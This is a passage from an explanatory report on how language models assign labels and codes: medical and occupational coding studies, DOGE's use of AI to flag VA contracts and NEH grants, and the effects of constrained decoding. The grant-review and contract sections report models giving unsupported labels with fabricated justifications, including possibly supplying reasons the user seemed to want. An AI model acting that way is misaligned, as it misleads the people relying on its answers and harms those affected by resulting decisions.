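*Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of added context. German hospitals bill operations with codes from an official catalog called OPS. The researchers gave GPT-5 a set of 100 reports on the removal of meningiomas, tumors of the membranes around the brain. The reports averaged about 500 words, far longer than the primary-care expressions, and each needed several codes.

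GPT-5 coded every report under five conditions: with no added context, with the 662-page catalog, with rules for the most common codes, with phrases that had triggered particular codes in 50 earlier reports, and with all three files. A report counted as correct only if all the applicable codes were right. "Hallucinations" covered both nonexistent codes and real codes that GPT-5 matched to the wrong content.

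| Added context | Reports coded correctly | Total mistakes | Hallucinations | Reports with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 132 | 105 | 37% |
| Catalog | 44% | 78 | 51 | 38% |
| Rules | 79% | 21 | 8 | 8% |
| Example phrases | 70% | 35 | 2 | 2% |
| All three | 86% | 14 | 6 | 6% |

(The paper also gives 66 wrongly coded reports for each of the first two conditions, which does not fit with 44 correct ones out of 100.)

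The catalog contained every valid code but did not raise accuracy. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because it describes the codes without explaining how to interpret them. The catalog halved the number of hallucinations but left the share of reports with at least one almost unchanged, so it mainly reduced the number of hallucinated codes per affected report. In 9% of reports, GPT-5 without added context produced only codes with no plausible connection to the operation, which never happened in the other conditions.

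The rules and example phrases did explain this, and also narrowed the choice to codes that matter for this operation. They worked much like hand-prepared search results. They also contained local knowledge, since the example phrases came from the same hospital as the test reports and the hospital's final coding served as the reference, so the gain might be smaller at other hospitals.

Averaged over the five conditions, GPT-5 gave 18.8 nonexistent codes and 15.6 misused codes per 100 reports. The nonexistent codes appeared in 6.2% of reports, at about three per affected report, and the misused codes appeared in 13%, at slightly more than one per affected report. A hospital that checked whether each code exists would therefore find more than half of the bad codes, but it would miss the misused codes, which appeared in about twice as many reports as the nonexistent ones.

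Adding context changed the kinds of mistakes GPT-5 made as well as their number. Hallucinations made up 80% of mistakes without context, 65% with the catalog, 38% with the rules and 6% with the example phrases. With all three files the share was 43%, but that is only 6 of 14 mistakes. The other mistakes included codes that GPT-5 left out, such as those for monitoring nerve function during the operation.

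This study tested one model on one type of operation at one hospital. It also provides little evidence about ambiguous texts, because a detailed surgical report usually contains the information the coder needs. Most of the model's misused codes are probably misclassifications rather than unsupported labels.

### Occupations

Job descriptions are closer to the support desk's messages, because they are short and often vague. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, first tested how well models recall codes from O\*NET-SOC, a United States classification with 1,016 occupations. Given an occupation's exact title, GPT-4o recalled the eight-digit code 91% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 55% of the time. Five cheaper models ranged from 8% to 67%. Every model was better at recalling the first two digits, which stand for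 a broad group.

The researchers then gave the five cheaper models 11,920 job titles with company names, taken from online résumés. In the simplest version, the model had to write the official title and code from memory. In the full version, the model wrote a first guess with a reason, a search engine found the ten entries most similar to that guess, and the model ranked them. The figures below are for prompts whose worked example quoted the official description of an occupation.

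| Model | Recalls the full code | Recalls the first two digits | Job titles, from memory | Job titles, with search and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 92% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 38% | 67% | 28% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 22% | 74% | 4% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 73% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 25% | 6% | 76% |

When the models produced codes from memory, the best was about twelve times as accurate as the worst, but search narrowed the gap to five percentage points. The search matched the description in each guess as well as the code, so a wrong code did little harm if the description was about right. Accuracy also depended on ranking. Without it, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 60% of the time.

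The job titles had no reference answers, so GPT-4o selected the best label from those the tested methods produced, or none if none applied. It agreed with a human annotator on about 82 of 100 records. The absolute figures are therefore less certain than the difference that search made, which is far too large to be explained by judging errors. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may have memorized more of the list.

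Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) used human codes as the reference in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and got much lower accuracy. Their system, OPERAG, assigns codes from ISCO-88, an international classification with 544 groups at four levels of detail. They tested it on 36,062 job descriptions, with a median length of ten words, from a study of lymphoma in eastern Asia. A search engine finds 30 candidate groups, and the model Qwen3-14B narrows them to five and then picks one. The system does this five times for each job and takes the majority answer.

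OPERAG gave the reference code for 42.6% of the jobs. Three older tools managed 18% to 26% on the same data, and human coding centers agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time. The search included the reference code among its 30 candidates in 87.8% of cases, and the model kept it among the final five in 69.4%. If every correct answer came from those five, the accuracy is roughly the product of the success rates at the three steps:

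$$0.878 \times 0.790 \times 0.614 = 0.426$$

Even with a perfect search engine, accuracy would have risen only to about 49% if the later steps had succeeded at the same rates. Most of the loss in accuracy came from choosing among real codes with similar descriptions.

Some job descriptions contained too little information to determine the code. ISCO-88 separates directors of larger companies from general managers of smaller ones, but the descriptions rarely mentioned company size. OPERAG matched the reference code for only 2.3% of the jobs that human coders had labeled "Directors and Chief Executives". Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the coders looked up the employers or followed a local rule. The model could do neither, so it had no basis for choosing between the two codes.

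ISCO-88 allows coders to avoid unsupported detail. A code that ends in zero can stand for a broader group, and the prompt instructed the model to use one whenever the description did not determine the last digit. Human coders had used 6110, the general code for crop growers, for 7.1% of all jobs. OPERAG assigned the same code in only 3.9% of those cases and assigned 6111, for growers of field crops and vegetables, in 47.3%.

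Langezaal and colleagues see this as a tendency to be too specific, but their error table also shows the opposite. OPERAG replaced the specific code with the broader one for 41.7% of mechanics of farm or industrial machinery and 21.7% of cooks. The model seems to have misjudged how much detail a description supports, rather than being consistently overconfident. Some disagreements may also come from the reference codes, which the original study had converted from a Chinese-language classification.

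These jobs were coded to estimate exposure to hazards such as dust and pesticides. Many neighboring codes have the same exposure, so a wrong code doesn't always change the estimate. Using OPERAG's codes, people were correctly classified as exposed or not in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the hazard. Among people who had been exposed according to the reference codes, 73% to 98% were classified correctly.

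The study can't show how often the model would have invented a code or declined to give one. The software repeated the request whenever an answer broke the required format, and the researchers excluded the 117 jobs that human coders could not classify.

### Real codes that the text does not support

A search engine always returns results, even for a text that fits no code. One of the primary-care expressions was the single letter "m". Its search results included diabetes (through the abbreviation "DM"), mania and poor sleep ("mau sono" in Portuguese). DeepSeek-R1 considered several of these and chose P73, the code for mania, because "mania" starts with "m". Its reasoning, which de Almeida and colleagues print in full, mentions the instruction to pick the best match but not that the same prompt allowed an empty answer.

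De Almeida and colleagues sorted DeepSeek-R1's wrong codes into three groups. In 49% of cases, the search results contained an acceptable code but the model chose another. In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code. In 16%, an acceptable code existed but the search had not found it. An empty answer would have been correct in the last two groups, just over half of the errors, but the model gave a code even though it was allowed to abstain. The same happened in the experiments that removed the correct option.

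GPT-4o was an exception. With ten candidates, it gave no usable code for 28% of the expressions for which it could have earned credit. Most of these were probably empty answers, since larger models rarely made format errors. When it did give a code, the code was acceptable 82% of the time, one of the highest rates for any model. But its F1 score of 0.77 was lower than that of the first search result, because an empty answer lowers the score as much as a wrong code when an acceptable code is on the list.

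Retrieval can also make errors harder to find. A model that answers "m" from memory might invent a code, which a lookup would catch. With search results in the prompt, the same model is more likely to return a real code such as P73, which passes every automatic check. Software that replaces an invalid code with the nearest valid one can hide errors in the same way.

Longer lists of candidates help only a little. The first ten search results contained no acceptable code for 16% of the primary-care expressions, and extending the list to 200 reduced that share to 13%.

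## Reports from labelling systems in use

The coding audits compared each code with an answer from experts. Organizations that use a model to label new texts seldom have such answers, so they learn of an error only when software rejects an output or someone rereads the text. Accounts of these errors come mostly from developers, journalists and court records.

### A list of 1,589 products

In *Undesired categories in multiclass classification with gpt-4o-mini*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes trying to match text collected from web pages with a list of 1,589 product references. The texts were 1 to 50 words long. The developer put the whole list in the prompt and instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to answer only with an item from it. Even at a temperature of 0, the model returned categories that were not on the list, and it sometimes put its answer in quotation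 marks or in a sentence. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, did not help.

The texts may have contributed to the out-of-set labels, because they contain strings that look like labels. One calls a router both "TUF Gaming AX6000" and "Tuf-Ax6000", and the developer wanted the first. If a model copied the second, a person would understand the answer, but software might not match it to the expected label. This is a guess, since the developer does not quote any of the invented categories.

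Another developer, who had fewer categories, reported "100% compliance" after switching to structured output, even at a temperature of 0.3, but did not say in that post how many texts the model labeled or whether the labels were right. Other commenters suggested arranging the categories in a hierarchy, so that each request offers fewer, and adding an option for texts that match nothing. One commenter warned that without that option, the model has to pick a listed category "regardless of the match or quality". It is unclear from the thread whether any of this solved the first developer's problem.

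### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. President Trump had set up DOGE that year to cut spending. An executive order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and ProPublica (2025) reported that Lavingia finished the first version of the tool on his second day on the job.

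The documents were long, but the program showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The main test was whether the contract directly supported patient care. Other instructions covered work that VA staff could do themselves, "soft services", and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the prompt did not define.

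The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica reported that the model "hallucinated" these values, but its separate analysis of the prompts attributes wrong values to more ordinary causes. Sometimes the model had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it copied an irrelevant number from the page, which is a reading error rather than fabrication. The repetition of one figure suggests a common source, perhaps a number in standard contract wording, but ProPublica does not identify one. Counting the most frequent values would have exposed the problem, and the correct values were available in a public database.

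In a less publicized error, the model gave a contract an unsupported label. It returned "not found" for every detail it was supposed to extract, then called the contract munchable anyway. Its output included the explanation "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", but the contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. The software could have held back any contract with no extracted details and sent it to a person.

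Other questionable labels came from the instructions. The model marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because the service was several steps removed from patient care. That is a fair reading of the main test, even though a hospital can't work without a connection. Another part of the prompt, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, exempted IT infrastructure that directly supported patient care, but left the model to decide how direct the support had to be. The prompt also included corrections for earlier mistakes, but ProPublica found that these covered only cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

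ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had since canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This does not prove the tool caused the cancellations. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, each after several reviews by its employees, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia said that no contract ended without human review and that VA staff had corrected the wrong values. He also acknowledged mistakes, blaming them partly on a lack of time and proper tools, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

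### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

A second DOGE project is better documented because it led to a lawsuit. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds museums, archives and scholars. In early 2025, after executive orders against DEI programs, its staff rated the grants it had made since January 2021 by how much they promoted DEI or related causes. They rated 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning no risk of promoting these causes.

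Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then submitted the description of each of those 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. According to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), the prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It instructed ChatGPT to start with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, keep the reply under 120 characters, and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". It did not define DEI or include an answer option for unclear cases. The descriptions were typically a paragraph long, and Fox did not give ChatGPT the grant applications.

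The table lists four of the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI. The first comes from the plaintiffs' statement and the second from the court's ruling, McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The other two come from a spreadsheet in the court record, the American Historical Association's *Exhibit 21* (2026).

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave | Is the label supported? |
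|---|---|---|
| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black people in Louisiana in 1873 | The event affected Black civil rights | Yes, on a broad reading of "relate at all" |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building and waste codes | The industry influenced city officials | No. The reason is accurate but has nothing to do with DEI |
| Cleaning and rehousing museum objects after a flood | The grant supports a collections intern | No. The description says nothing about who the intern is |
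| Digitizing the papers of Thomas Gage, an 18th-century British general | "promoting inclusivity and diversity in historical research" | No. The description mentions neither |

The Gage explanation also contains fabricated content, an aim that does not appear in the project's description. The plastics reply showed format drift, running to about 180 characters and using the forbidden phrase "this description", but it began with "Yes.", so the label was still easy to read.

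As the first row shows, a disputed "Yes" is not always an error by the model. Staff had rated whether grants promoted DEI, while the prompt asked whether they related to it at all, which is a much broader test. Fox also testified that he regarded any grant about a particular minority group as DEI. ChatGPT labeled the Colfax documentary correctly by that standard, so the objection is to the standard rather than to the model's answer.

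The explanations may have been weak partly because the answer came first. Unless a model reasons before replying, it writes "Yes." and then an explanation that fits. Another possible cause, suggested by McMahon, the federal judge in the case, is that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. The ruling cites no test of this idea, such as running the same descriptions with a neutral prompt, and ChatGPT did answer "No" for many grants.

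The plaintiffs' statement does not give the number of grants for which ChatGPT answered "Yes". Its total of 1,057 "DEI" grants combines ChatGPT's answers with the grants that staff had already flagged. It also mentions about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If those were all the grants for which ChatGPT answered "No", it answered "Yes" for roughly 760 of the 1,162, or about two-thirds.

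Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, noticed bad labels, but McMahon found that he had no meaningful control over what happened to the grants. He saw the explanations in a spreadsheet without knowing that ChatGPT had written them. He told Fox in an email that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where an explanation showed no DEI component, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected that advice. In April 2025 DOGE terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

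The labels probably changed fewer outcomes than it would appear from these numbers. DOGE presumed that the roughly 400 unflagged grants were wasteful and canceled most of them too. About 40 grants survived, and DOGE did not let NEH officials save any that DOGE considered related to DEI. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised a grant's chance of survival from almost nothing to about one in ten. The case is better evidence that unsupported labels can be used as official reasons for decisions than that they determined the decisions here.

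In testimony published by the American Historical Association (2026), Fox said he had read the full descriptions himself before judging grants. When asked about remorse, he said he was sorry for the people affected but that reducing government spending mattered more. The government's lawyers called ChatGPT an "intermediary step" and argued that it was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. According to SDNY Blog, McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, and nobody had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense.

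On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the Constitution's protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The ruling permanently barred the government from enforcing them, and the agency has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

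### How the errors came to light

The developer with 1,589 products could see the invented categories in the output. The errors in the government cases took much more effort to uncover. ProPublica needed a source to provide the code and the list of flagged contracts. In the grants case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. The ChatGPT spreadsheets appeared only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

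Most organizations never face a search like that. Suppose the support desk's model labels "It still hasn't gone through" as *billing*, but the message is about a password reset. The billing team forwards it to the technical team, and the customer gets an answer a day late. Nobody learns that the label was a guess unless someone counts forwarded messages and compares them with their original labels.

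The errors that do surface are also mostly false positives. Scholars who lost grants had a reason to sue, but nobody had a reason to complain about a grant that ChatGPT wrongly cleared. Similarly, ProPublica examined contracts that the tool had flagged, so its examples provide little information about wasteful contracts that the tool missed.

None of these accounts shows how often the failures happen. The forum post gives no counts, and journalists and lawyers choose the most striking examples. Researchers could, however, estimate a rate for the grants case. *Federal Government Used ChatGPT for Decision to Cut Grant* (The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2026) describes a 248-page document in evidence that contains over 1,100 prompts and ChatGPT's replies. They would first have to agree on a definition of DEI, which the prompt never gave. They could then draw 200 of the roughly 760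 "Yes" answers at random and have several people check them against the descriptions. If these readers judged 40 of the 200 labels unsupported, the rate among all 760 would probably lie between 15% and 25%.

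## Restricting the model to valid labels

Structured output, which one developer on OpenAI's forum credited with full compliance, enforces the label set while the model is writing. It usually relies on constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that could not lead to a permitted output at each step. The software checks tokens against the label set without considering the text being classified, so it can prevent labels outside the set but not permitted labels that the text doesn't support.

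### How the software blocks tokens

The software first arranges the labels in a prefix tree, or trie, in which labels that start with the same tokens share a path until they differ. If each word is one token, the tree for the five-point sentiment scale in Cook and Song's tests has four branches at the root: "very", "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The "very" branch then splits into "positive" and "negative". Every path ends with the token that ends the response, so the model can't add text such as "because the acting was good" after the label.

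Generation then repeats four steps until a label is complete:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The software sets the probability of every token that leaves the tree to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, $Z$, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, by greedy decoding or sampling, and moves along that branch.

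Suppose that for one film review the model gives "very" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, "positive" 0.20, "neutral" 0.07 and "negative" 0.03. The other 0.40 goes to invalid tokens such as "Answer" and "The". The valid tokens sum to $Z = 0.60$, so rescaling raises "very" to 0.50 and "positive" to 0.33. After "very", the model gives 0.40 to "positive", 0.10 to "negative" and 0.50 to invalid words such as "good". $Z$ is now 0.50, so rescaling raises "positive" to 0.80. The restricted probability of "very positive" is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40.

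The table compares the labels' probabilities with and without the restriction, assuming that the model always stops after a complete label. The last column divides each label's unrestricted probability by the total for all valid labels, 0.45, to give its share of the valid outputs the model produces without the restriction.

| Label | Unrestricted | Restricted token by token | Share of valid outputs |
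|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| positive | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| neutral | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| very negative | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| negative | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The restriction has changed the most likely label from "positive" to "very positive". Without it, half of the responses that start with "very" continue with something off the list, such as "very good". The software blocks "good" only after the model has generated "very", so the two labels that start with "very" receive all of that word's probability. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves more generally that token-by-token blocking makes every finished output valid, but that the probabilities of these outputs can differ from those of the model's own valid outputs.

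Software can avoid this distortion by computing the full probability of every label and choosing the highest. The distortion seems to matter little in ordinary classification. In Cook and Song's tests, greedy blocking and full-label comparison both averaged 72.3% accuracy over nine models and five data sets.

### Lists, letters and special tokens

Commercial services usually accept the label set in a JSON schema. The support desk's schema could have a label field that accepts only "billing", "delivery" or "technical". JSON mode, a looser setting, is meant only to produce valid JSON, so it would allow "account problem" in the label field. Even the strict schema doesn't restrict the text in any explanation field, where the model can still invent a declined card.

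Some systems replace each label with a letter or another single-token code, so that the model has to produce only one token. Cook and Song found that this lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. With restricted plain-text answers, accuracy fell from 72.3% with full labels to 66.7% with codes. It fell by almost as much without restriction, from 72.4% to 67.1%, so the drop came from the codes rather than the restriction. One possible reason is that models tend to choose particular option letters whatever the options are. The largest Gemma model's accuracy barely changed, at 80.2% with restricted full labels and 79.8% with restricted codes.

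Even tokens that look the same can give different results. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for the digit 5 and the digit 5 with a space before it. In *Lost in Space*, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the similarity of "train" and "underground" from 1 to 5, and its rating depended on which digit tokens the software permitted. Across the study, tokens with a leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%, although the two Phi models did not benefit. The models tested date from 2024, and the differences between output formats were largest in the smaller ones.

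Another approach adds new tokens to the vocabulary that serve only as labels. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system with up to 500 of them. The system doesn't use digits as labels because digits can also occur in the text and a number like 100 may take several tokens. During training, the researchers shuffled which token stood for which label, so the model had to rely on the label descriptions in the prompt. Without the shuffling, models memorized the pairings and failed on new ones. On Salesforce's own customer-intent data, the system reached 85.5% accuracy, about the same as the best general models, and answered in roughly half a second. Its output step closely resembles a conventional classifier's, with one slot per category, so it assigns a label to every text unless one of the tokens means "none".

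All these methods can prevent the model from reasoning before it answers. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model write freely and applied the restriction only after it produced a trigger token. The choice of trigger made little difference on classification tasks but mattered for mathematics. When an opening brace could act as the trigger, the restriction sometimes interrupted the reasoning, and Qwen3.5-9B solved 62% of a set of school math problems. It solved 93% when the end-of-response token was the only trigger.

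In tests of two models from 2024 on four classification tasks, letting the model reason before answering was more accurate than restricting its whole response in six of eight comparisons. The biggest gain was for Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy rose from 39.5% to 74.0% on a task about stereotypes. Some of the study's figures came from earlier experiments with faulty prompts, so the restriction may not explain the whole gap.

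The restricted answer can also contradict the reasoning before it. In one mathematics response, the reasoning ended with $52,500 and the restricted field contained 52. A support-desk model might reason that "it" in a customer's message could mean a payment or a password reset, conclude that someone should ask the customer, and still have to output *billing*. Saving the reasoning would at least let a reader see that the label was a guess.

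### When restriction cannot lower accuracy

Under certain conditions, restriction provably cannot lower expected accuracy. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning fixed, and assume that the restriction permits the right answer, $y^*$. At each step on the path to $y^*$, the software divides the probability of the next token by $Z_t$, the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. Over the whole answer, this gives

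$$p_{\text{restricted}}(y^* \mid x) = \frac{p(y^* \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \geq p(y^* \mid x)$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by it can't reduce the probability of the right answer. If "very positive" is right for the film review, its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.12/(0.60 × 0.50), or 0.40.

The formula describes sampling, but greedy decoding is safe for a similar reason. If the free response is exactly the right label, each of its tokens was the most probable one in the whole vocabulary, and it remains so after the software blocks some of the others.

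The proof counts every invalid output as wrong, so it doesn't show that restriction can make wrong labels more common. Suppose the right label for the review is "positive". Without restriction, sampling returns the right label 20% of the time, a wrong label 25% of the time and an invalid output 55% of the time. With restriction, it returns the right label 33% of the time and a wrong one 67% of the time. Accuracy over all texts rises, in line with the proof, but the accuracy of the labels that reach the database falls from 44% to 33%.

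The condition about format also matters in practice. If a lenient parser would accept "Answer: positive", the unconstrained model can be marked correct for a response that the tree doesn't contain. This probably happened with Llama 3.2 1B on the banking questions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a schema must permit every format the user would accept, including JSON inside a code fence if that counts as correct.

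The proof doesn't apply when no permitted label is right. Suppose the unrestricted model answers "none of these" to "Are you hiring drivers?" 60% of the time, and a human grader accepts that answer. Restricting the model to *billing*, *delivery* and *technical* lowers its accuracy on this message from 60% to zero. The proof also doesn't cover ambiguous messages, because they have no single right answer $y^*$.

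### When the blocked response was the better one

Suppose a model has to label messages as "spam" or "not spam", and one message reads: "Your parcel is on hold. Confirm your address to release it." This could come from a courier or a scammer. The model gives "spam" a probability of 0.02, "not spam" 0.01, and a request for more context 0.97. Constrained decoding blocks the request and rescales the rest:

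$$p_{\text{restricted}}(\text{spam}) = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.01} \approx 0.67$$

The software now reports "spam" with an apparent probability of 67%, and greedy decoding would return that label every time. Without the restriction, the model would almost always have asked for context, an off-task output that any parser would detect, instead of returning an unsupported label.

For a different message, the model might assign a probability of 0.66 to "spam", 0.33 to "not spam" and 0.01 to everything else. Rescaling would again give "spam" 67%. It would remove the only difference between the two results, which is the label mass of 0.03 for the first message and 0.99 for the second.

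*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) and *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) both measure how far restriction moves a model from its own preferences. At each step, the measure is

$$-\ln Z$$

This value is about 3.5 for the first message and 0.01 for the second, if each response is treated as a single step. It is small when the model was already likely to write a valid label and large when the software has to override the model.

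### The dispute over accuracy

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether restricting the output format makes models less accurate. Most of the evidence comes from reasoning tasks, where the restriction can affect a long chain of text rather than a short label.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) compared free text with several ways of obtaining structured answers. On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally gave worse results. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.6% of school mathematics problems in free text, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with an enforced schema. Part of the loss on such tasks came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode response.

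On classification, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was markedly better at choosing among 49 diagnoses in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced errors.

In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company with a commercial interest in the question because it makes the constrained decoding library Outlines. Kurt mainly objected that the free and restricted conditions used different prompts. One JSON prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. Scores also depended heavily on the parser. The same stored answers to the letter puzzle scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with a second language model as the parser, and 61% with more tolerant patterns.

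Kurt reran three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and the model scored slightly higher with restriction on each (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%). The four-point gain, on the letter puzzle, amounts to six of 150 answers. The rerun is good evidence that restriction doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy. *Thinking Before Constraining* later found more faults in the 2024 prompts, including an instruction to pick one of "four choices" followed by seven letters.

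In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models and found that restricting output often made models trained to follow instructions worse at generation tasks but left their classification performance stable. Models without that training often improved.

Studies in 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six models on three tasks with four formats. Average accuracy was 61.5% when models answered in free form, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the drop in accuracy came from asking for a format. Enforcement raised compliance from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not make the answers more accurate.

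*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON barely reduced accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems, while enforcing it reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The loss varies so much between models that an average is a poor guide to any particular one.

*Constrained Decoding* reports gains from restriction when the prompt and expected format stay the same, but many of these gains come from strict scoring. In JSON format, restriction raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics from 56.7% to 90.9% and the share of readable responses from 62.6% to 99.8%. The study counted JSON inside a code fence as a failure, so a more tolerant parser might have recovered some of those answers without restriction.

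The same paper includes a small experiment closer to ordinary labeling. Four models classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and the prompt asked for exactly one word. The experiment compared free generation, output restricted to the two labels, and output restricted to substitute words such as "good", "impressive", "bad" and "disappointing". With the substitute words, the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative".

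| Permitted output | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Only the two labels | 81.6% | 92.6% | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| Only substitute words | 76.0% | 83.4% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

Restricting the models to the real labels made almost no difference, probably because they nearly always gave one of those labels anyway. Cook and Song found the same on a wider range of tasks, with average accuracy of 72.4% for free generation and 72.3% for greedy constrained decoding. The substitute words lowered scores by 6 to 9 points, which suggests that the permitted outputs should match the labels in the prompt.

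There is little reason to expect that restricting the model to short labels will reduce accuracy overall, except perhaps with very small models or single-letter codes. These averages are weaker evidence for ambiguous texts, because most of the test texts had one accepted label on the list.

### An "unclear" option and a record of label mass

Adding "unclear" to the label set is one way to keep the information in a blocked response. The new label has to appear in both the prompt and the tree. Suppose the support team adds it only to the tree, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 for the parcel message. After rescaling, "unclear" has only 0.001/0.031, or 3%, and "spam" still wins. If the prompt also includes "unclear", the model may give that label most of the probability it previously gave to its request for context. If "unclear" then has a probability of 0.90 and the two original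 labels are unchanged, rescaling raises it to 97%.

Models don't always use such an option, as the tests without a correct label showed, and restricting their output can make them use it less. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models a user's request and ten software tools, and asked them to name the right tool or answer "None". Every version used the same prompt, and the restricted version allowed only the ten names and "None". The table gives the results for requests in English.

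| Model | Correct "None", free | Correct "None", restricted | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

Restriction made the models better at naming a tool when one was suitable, but worse at declining when none was. Most of the largest model's improvement in naming tools came from stopping the response at the end of the first line, without blocking any tokens. In Korean, that stopping rule lowered the smallest model's rate of correct "None" answers by 20 points, and the rate rose by 19.5 points when Lee also restricted the tokens. Much of the benefit of restriction came from making unreadable answers readable. Of 698 wrong answers that it changed to a correct "None", 545 had been unreadable.

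The study tested tool choice rather than text classification, and its prompts omitted the chat template that these models normally use. It still shows that a small model may choose "none" less often from a list of permitted answers than it would in free text.

The other way to keep the information is to record the label mass before rescaling. The support desk's software could then send any message with a low label mass to a person, whatever label the model gave it. In an exploratory analysis, Lee compared the loss of correct "None" answers with the probability that the restriction blocked at the first token. The blocked probability strongly predicted the loss when it was above about 0.48, but not when it was lower. A first-token label mass of about one half might therefore be a reasonable threshold to try, though other models and tasks could need a different one.

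Label mass can be low because the text is unclear or because the model tends to begin with an opening such as "Answer:". When Lee used the chat template, the median blocked probability was at least 0.85 for all three models in both languages, partly because the models tended to start by repeating the word "tool". Software can reduce this problem by writing the opening itself. For JSON answers, Cook and Song supplied everything up to the label, so the model's next token should be the start of a label. If the label mass is still low, an unclear text is a more likely explanation.

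If a provider doesn't return enough token probabilities, a user can run the same prompt on a few hundred texts without restricting the output and read the responses that aren't valid labels. Requests for context would suggest that the label set needs an "unclear" option, and repeated invented labels would suggest that it lacks a category.

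## Checking and repairing outputs after generation

Some users can't restrict a model's output, and others prefer free responses because a model's request for context can show that a text is unclear. In both cases, software has to check each response after the model writes it.

### A checking procedure

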